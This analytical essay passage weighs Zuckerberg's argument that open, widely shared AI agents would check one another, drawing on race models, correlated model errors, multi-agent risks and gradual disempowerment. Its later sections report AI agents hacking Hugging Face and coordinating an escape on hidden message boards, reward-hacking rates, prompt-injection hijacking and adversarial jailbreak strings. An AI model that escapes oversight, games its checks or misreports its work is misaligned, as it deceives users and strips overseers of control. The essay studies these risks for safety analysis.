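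Less than a week after Moonshot released the model, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission. It also raised the possibility of sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Axios reported that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his office viewed Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Giving away this strong model seems to have made a rival government more hostile, although officials objected mainly to how they thought its developer had built it.

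Many of the model's potential users reacted differently. Hundreds of companies signed the letter against premature restrictions on open weights, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Sharing a model may therefore win over its users without reassuring the governments that compete over it.

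Governments have good reason to remain suspicious, because they can't tell from a published model what its developer, or its developer's government, has kept back. If Amodei is right about secret military models, being able to download Kimi K3 for free should give American officials little reassurance. Chinese officials could say the same about Amazon's Ergo.

### Zuckerberg on America's lead

Zuckerberg's claims about competition partly support the objection. He writes in Meta's August essay that companies copy innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced models. He thinks falling behind in AI overall would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting security problem than any specific AI danger. So besides export controls and quick releases, he wants the United States to build power plants and data centers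 faster.

If the United States could lose its lead through a month's delay, no American company could take six months to finish its safety work. He concedes that labs with a longer lead could take more time, which is close to the main claim of the race objection. Yet he wants to protect distillation and publish American models, both of which help followers.

He could reply that American companies should have only short leads over one another, so that none dominates, but that the United States should have a long lead over China. Export controls serve that aim, but open weights don't, because people in China can download them too. Legal protection for distillation might help American companies more than Chinese ones, if Chinese developers already distill models regardless of the rules. Zuckerberg argues that the United States can't lead in open models if it restricts itself in this way.

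His worry about a one-month delay is probably exaggerated. If China is 3 to 12 months behind, a month's delay would use up between a twelfth and a third of the American lead. But a delayed release also slows down anyone waiting to distill the new model. If half of a follower's progress came from imitating the leader's latest models, a month's delay would shorten the lead by only about two weeks.

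Some evidence supports him. Axios notes that Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, and that ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivaled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But overall benchmarks can understate a lead in dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models in the British and American test on flaws in Chrome.

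Epoch AI considers compute the most important factor in who can compete at the frontier, and the United States has a large advantage in it. Huawei's next AI chip should perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware. Zhipu AI has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips. These limits could give American developers time for a short delay. Epoch AI is much less sure about the longer term, since China may catch up in making chips.

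### Racing in secret

Closed development doesn't prevent a race. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh describes executives who fear the technology they are competing to build. Their companies keep the weights of their best models private, but the executives still feel unable to slow down alone, which is why Amodei and Altman want pacing agreements.

Secrecy can even start a race. The United States began its atomic bomb project partly out of fear that Germany would build one first, but the German program never came close. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up, he left Los Alamos, but nearly everyone else carried on. This is a reason to be careful with the finding that ignorance makes a race safer, because ignorant teams in the model still judge the odds correctly, while frightened governments may assume the worst.

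The size of the prize may matter more than whether AI is developed openly or secretly. If the winner could dominate everyone else permanently, losing would seem nearly as bad as a disaster, and enmity would be close to 1. A lead of 0.3 would then give a safety of 0.3, and a 70% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 with an enmity of 0.2 would lower that chance to 50%. So a world that shared its AI could be less dangerous than a secretive one, even with a much closer race, if the losers believed they would share in the winner's success.

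OpenAI's 2018 charter made a similar promise. OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. Zuckerberg's promise to give everyone superintelligence could also reduce the fear of losing, but it is less convincing abroad, because he wants the United States to keep its lead and restrict other countries' access to chips. A jointly owned project like MacAskill's might reassure its members more, since they would have votes and a share of the profits.

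Sharing could also make winning less profitable. Bostrom points out that companies invest less in research if others can use the results for free, which might slow the whole race. He finds the overall effect unclear, partly because openness also saves researchers from repeating one another's work, but he thinks a single developer that became more open would probably speed up progress.

Openness could still add to the danger, even though closed companies race too. A developer could reduce any added danger by publishing its safety methods at once but its weights only after several rivals had models at least as good. A release that late barely changes the gap between the top two companies. Amazon's Ergo roughly fits this pattern, since it was almost six months behind when it came out.

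The drawback is that people who rely on open weights would always be about six months behind. That may be tolerable now, but as AI takes over more of the research, each month brings more progress, so the same six-month delay would leave them further and further behind the companies that keep the newest models.

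## Whether many AI systems would check one another

How far people's agents lag behind the best AI also matters for safety, because Zuckerberg expects those agents to restrain one another, along with any AI that pursues goals of its own. Meta's August essay compares this to the way people and businesses limit one another in an ordinary economy. For it to work among AI agents, several things would have to be true:

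- Comparable strength: no system can overpower the others that might oppose it.
- Independent failures: the agents don't all go wrong at once, or in the same way.
- Faithful service: each agent works for its user, and not for its developer, an intruder or itself.
- Rules that punish aggression: whoever attacks the others loses more than they gain.

Human societies only partly meet these conditions and mostly still function. Superintelligent agents might fall much further short of them and leave people less time to react.

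### How fast one system could pull ahead

Suppose a self-improving system runs on a share *s* of the world's compute and gets *g* times as much intelligence from each computer as everyone else does. The ratio of its intelligence to everyone else's combined is then *s* × *g*/(1 − *s*). With Zuckerberg's hundredfold gain and 1% of the compute, the ratio is 0.01 × 100/0.99, or just over 1.

He proposes devoting most compute to people's own goals, which keeps *s* small. But if labs cut self-improvement from 20% of the world's compute to 10%, the efficiency advantage that the system needs to match everyone else rises only from 4 times to 9 times.

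The advantage also depends on how long improvements take to reach ordinary users. If everyone's agents got each improvement on the day a lab found it, *g* would stay at 1, and a system with a minority of the compute could never catch up with the rest. The table shows how far behind users' agents could be before the self-improving system matched all of them together. The past pace is taken to be a doubling of efficiency every eight months, roughly what researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 for language models.

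| Share of compute used for self-improvement | Advantage needed to match everyone else | Lag that gives this advantage at the past pace | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 53 months | 27 months | 5 months |
| 10% | 9 times | 25 months | 13 months | 2.5 months |
| 20% | 4 times | 16 months | 8 months | 1.6 months |
| 33% | 2 times | 8 months | 4 months | 0.8 months |

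At the past pace of AI progress, Zuckerberg's remedy seems to leave a comfortable margin, since the public usually gets new models within months. At ten times that pace, a seven-week lead over the public would be enough for a system with a fifth of the world's compute to match everyone else combined. A 30-day government review would take up more than half of that time.

This supports his complaint about labs that keep their best models for themselves. But his alternative also has a drawback, because a lab that released every improvement immediately would have no time to test any of them. The faster AI improves, the harder it is to both maintain a balance of power and release models carefully.

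Zuckerberg also hopes that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time, but by the same arithmetic, even a short lead would matter much more if progress sped up. A three-month lead gives a lab a 1.3-fold advantage in efficiency at the past pace of progress, but a 13-fold advantage at ten times that pace.

The formula is crude. It overstates the danger because doubling a system's compute doesn't double what it can do in the world, where it also needs money, machines and people's cooperation. But comparing the system with everyone else combined understates the danger, because everyone else would have to notice the threat and join forces. A system much weaker than all its rivals together could still defeat them one at a time.

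### What METR found at Anthropic

It is hard to say which column of the table best describes the present, and most of the public evidence comes from a single company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They found that an index combining many benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

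Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's other main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Besides tentatively attributing most of the speed-up to AI's help, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff said that AI mainly assisted them and did little research entirely on its own. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

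Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. His worry about the race is reasonable, but a balance of power requires rivals to keep up, and secrecy about the causes of the leader's progress makes that less likely.

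The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-time jump a year later, which would be no reason to expect another. METR itself acknowledges that causes other than help from AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

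In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, writes that the findings are strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. For progress to keep accelerating, each round of self-improvement would have to be faster than the one before. Anthropic's experience shows that better models already do a lot more research, but researchers, human or artificial, may later have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

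So progress on these benchmarks has roughly doubled in speed, and nobody has shown that a tenfold speed-up is coming. Benchmark scores also aren't the same as efficiency, so they match the table only loosely. Still, NDTV Profit reproduces a November post in which Amodei says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. If the company closest to full self-improvement thinks that, a plan for the balance of power should still work if AI progress is more than twice as fast as in the past.

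### Billions of agents on a few models

Comparable strength isn't enough for agents to check one another if they share the same flaws. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful and ten other agents are watching, each with a 10% chance of missing it. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten run on the same model and have the same blind spot, it is 10%. With three models that fail independently, it is 0.1%, however many agents run on each. Protection depends on the number of independent models, and a world with billions of personal agents might have only a few.

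Even models from different companies aren't fully independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. Developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, and distillation makes a follower's model even more like the leader's. Zuckerberg wants to protect distillation, so one of his policies for spreading AI widely could make AI systems worse at catching one another's errors.

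Attackers can also exploit flaws that AI systems share. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that made the models ignore their safety training. The same strings often worked on closed models from other companies.

Some of Gray Swan's tests hide malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Attackers who had 15 attempts hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Open-weight models were generally easier to hijack. If a million people's agents ran on a model like Nvidia's and read the same web page, one hidden message could make many of them act against their users on the same day.

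Developers could reduce this problem by training their models on different data and with different methods, and by testing which failures the models share. A regulator could also require the systems that monitor a critical service to run on a different model from the systems that provide it. But an auction for compute doesn't reward users for choosing a rare model, so the market alone may produce less variety than safety requires.

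### Agents that collude and agents that fight

Agents with different owners may also interact in ways that no owner wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, groups such failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals still fail to work together. In conflict, agents with opposed goals do damage that all of them would have preferred to avoid. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or monitor one another.

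Pricing software can collude without a conspiracy. In a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. The algorithms couldn't communicate and nobody told them to collude, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both returned to high ones. The algorithms did check each other, but in a way that kept prices high for customers.

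The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July are a more worrying example. Platformer reported that they planned their escape on secret message boards and rebuilt the boards after OpenAI deleted them. The episode shows that adding more agents doesn't automatically provide more checks. It doesn't show that rival users' agents would conspire, because these agents all came from one company and weren't serving different people.

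Conflict is possible even when everyone obeys the rules. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the main American share index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss that afternoon. A large automated sale set off the fall, and other trading programs made it worse by reacting to one another. Regulators later strengthened the rules that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. People had time to repair the damage because a stock exchange can cancel trades, but nobody can cancel an attack on a power grid that has already caused a blackout.

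Two equally strong parties may still have reason to attack each other. Suppose each values peaceful sharing at 50, winning everything at 100 and losing at 0. Attacking then has a higher expected value than sharing if the side that strikes first has a better than even chance of winning, which it may have if a surprise attack can disable the victim's computers. To keep the peace, someone else has to be able to identify the attacker and penalize it.

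In Zuckerberg's examples, courts and governments already keep competitors in check. A company that hacks a competitor risks prosecution, which is a large part of why most companies compete on price instead. But his theory depends on those institutions restraining owners of superintelligence, who might be stronger than the police. His proposal to keep defenders better equipped than attackers would help.

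AI could make some of these problems easier to solve. Agents can watch a network all day, compare evidence quickly and help their owners agree on a penalty before an attacker gets far. Agents might also be able to prove to one another that they will keep a promise, for instance by showing part of their code, which people can't do. Hammond and colleagues want researchers to study groups of agents before companies deploy them at scale, because testing agents one at a time would miss most of these effects.

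### Whether wide use shows that agents serve their users

Zuckerberg's argument also requires agents that really work for their users, and he expects mass adoption to show that they do. AI is already popular enough to test this. For example, hundreds of millions of people have had access to Claude, and many of them let AI agents handle their work.

Gray Swan measured how often AI agents "reward hack" when they get the chance, meaning they get a good score without doing the task, such as by making a check pass on broken software. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

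The best of these figures are encouraging and show that developers can train models to cheat much less. But people also use the models with the worst figures. Gray Swan thinks the rate should be close to zero, because agents face such temptations many times a day. If a billion agents each faced one a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean eight million dishonest actions daily.

A second test, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, puts the chance of cheating at 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's own Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, so the results depend a lot on the tasks. The center gave Anthropic's model the lowest of these rates even though it had arranged the statement calling the company unsafe.

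Most of these shortcuts would do little harm, and cheating on a task is different from betraying a user. But cheating matters for mutual checking because monitoring is also a task. An agent that has learned to satisfy its grader might report that it found nothing suspicious without having looked.

Rare and serious failures are harder to measure than cheating. In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They worked only from that report,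 and described their review as relatively lightweight.

This is close to a direct test of Zuckerberg's inference. Enormous numbers of people had used and scrutinized Claude models, yet specialists still couldn't tell whether the strongest ones were safe because they were aligned or because they lacked the ability to do harm. If they lacked the ability, that protection will disappear as the models improve, and users may notice nothing beforehand. METR reached a similar conclusion about the risk from automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

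Mass adoption gives developers a commercial reason to fix the failures that customers can see, but somebody has to inspect the models and the training process to find the rest.

### Losing influence while every agent obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI agent faithfully did what its user asked. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. Voting and consumer choice also help, but they work best while people do the jobs, understand the decisions and create the ideas.

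Suppose a shop owner has to approve every order her AI agent suggests, while a competitor lets his agent decide alone. The competitor reacts faster and charges less, so she lets her agent decide too in order to keep her customers. Her agent hasn't disobeyed her, and nobody has seized control. After enough such choices, AI systems make most decisions in the economy with little human involvement.

The same can happen in government and culture. Officials may use AI to draft rules because companies' AI-written submissions have become too long for people to read. People may come to prefer news, stories and companions that AI produces, and ideas would then spread because they suit machines competing for attention. Today, voters can use the state to restrain companies, and journalists can expose wrongdoing by either. Kulveit and colleagues fear that as people matter less in each of these areas,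 they will have less power to correct the others.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), has a similar fear. He worries less about killer robots than about a time, perhaps in 5 or 20 years, when nobody understands finance, politics or science anymore.

Unlike the intelligence curse, this doesn't need selfish rulers or rich owners. Competition is enough to drive it, and Zuckerberg relies on competition to keep people safe. A perfect balance between the shop owner's agent and her competitor's wouldn't give either owner a reason to take decisions back. It might make them less willing to, since the more evenly matched the agents are, the more easily either owner could fall behind by being slow.

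One objection is that an agent that served its owner's long-term interests would warn her about this. It could also help her find others in the same position and campaign for a law. That might work, and it is a good reason to want agents that do more than follow instructions. But a warning would not be enough by itself, because an owner who understands what is happening may still lose her customers if she acts alone, just as a fishing crew may know that the stock is collapsing and still have to fish.

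People have solved such problems before, through fishing quotas and limits on working hours. They could require human decisions in courts, elections and the use of force, but they would have to do so while officials still depend on their votes and work. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how much influence people have in each area, to catch any decline before it becomes hard to reverse. It is very uncertain how likely the whole process is, because nobody has seen an economy that doesn't need people.

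### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

On November 25, AI companies began to quarrel publicly over how much authority to hand over to AI. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

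Executives at rival companies had been speaking against such ideas without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro reported that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference that month.

Mills linked the view to Amodei by citing his past remarks. In a February interview, Amodei had talked about "life-critical, safety-critical cases" in which people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

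The same day, Amodei rejected the view attributed to him. He wrote that he doesn't believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it is "absurd to suggest that I do". He argued that advocates of autocracy have long promised faster and better decisions, and that people should refuse autocracy even if the promise is true, because legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Axios told Newsweek it stood by its report.

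In his essays, he repeatedly calls for democratic control of AI, which supports his account of his own position. His post didn't cover what his employees believe. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that the idea is "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, although some of them expect a handover without wanting one.

Amodei also distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He has mixed views on automating tasks, and would limit automation that could make AI improve too fast or put too many people out of work. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talk about human control while selling products that automate as much as Anthropic's do.

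He has a point about the products. Wang, Altman and Amodei all say that people should stay in charge, yet their companies all sell agents that make more decisions every year. But the distinction between tasks and government is less clear than he suggests. Braking a car is plainly a task, but an AI that decides which patients get an operation first, or which streets the police patrol, completes a task and governs people at the same time. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society could hand over its government through thousands of such tasks without deciding to.

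### One system or several

The best defense of a balance of power is that a single superintelligence would have no outside check. Zuckerberg warns of a system that "cannot be checked by other systems". People could inspect it, but they would probably need AI to understand what it was doing, and the only AI good enough would be the system itself. Human inspectors also have little power of their own so far. Mother Jones notes that the access evaluators such as METR get depends on company policies.

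Whether several systems are safer than one depends on how much damage a single bad one can do. Suppose each system has an independent 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. With three systems, the chance that all are misaligned is only 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is misaligned rises to 27%. Three systems are therefore far safer than one if the good ones can contain a bad one, but more dangerous if a single bad system can start a pandemic before the others react.

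The case for several systems is therefore strongest against a slow seizure of power, which others have time to notice and resist, and weakest against fast, irreversible attacks. It also depends on several strong developers whose models fail in different ways. Billions of personal agents running on the same three models would give people other benefits but would barely change the 0.1% or the 27%.
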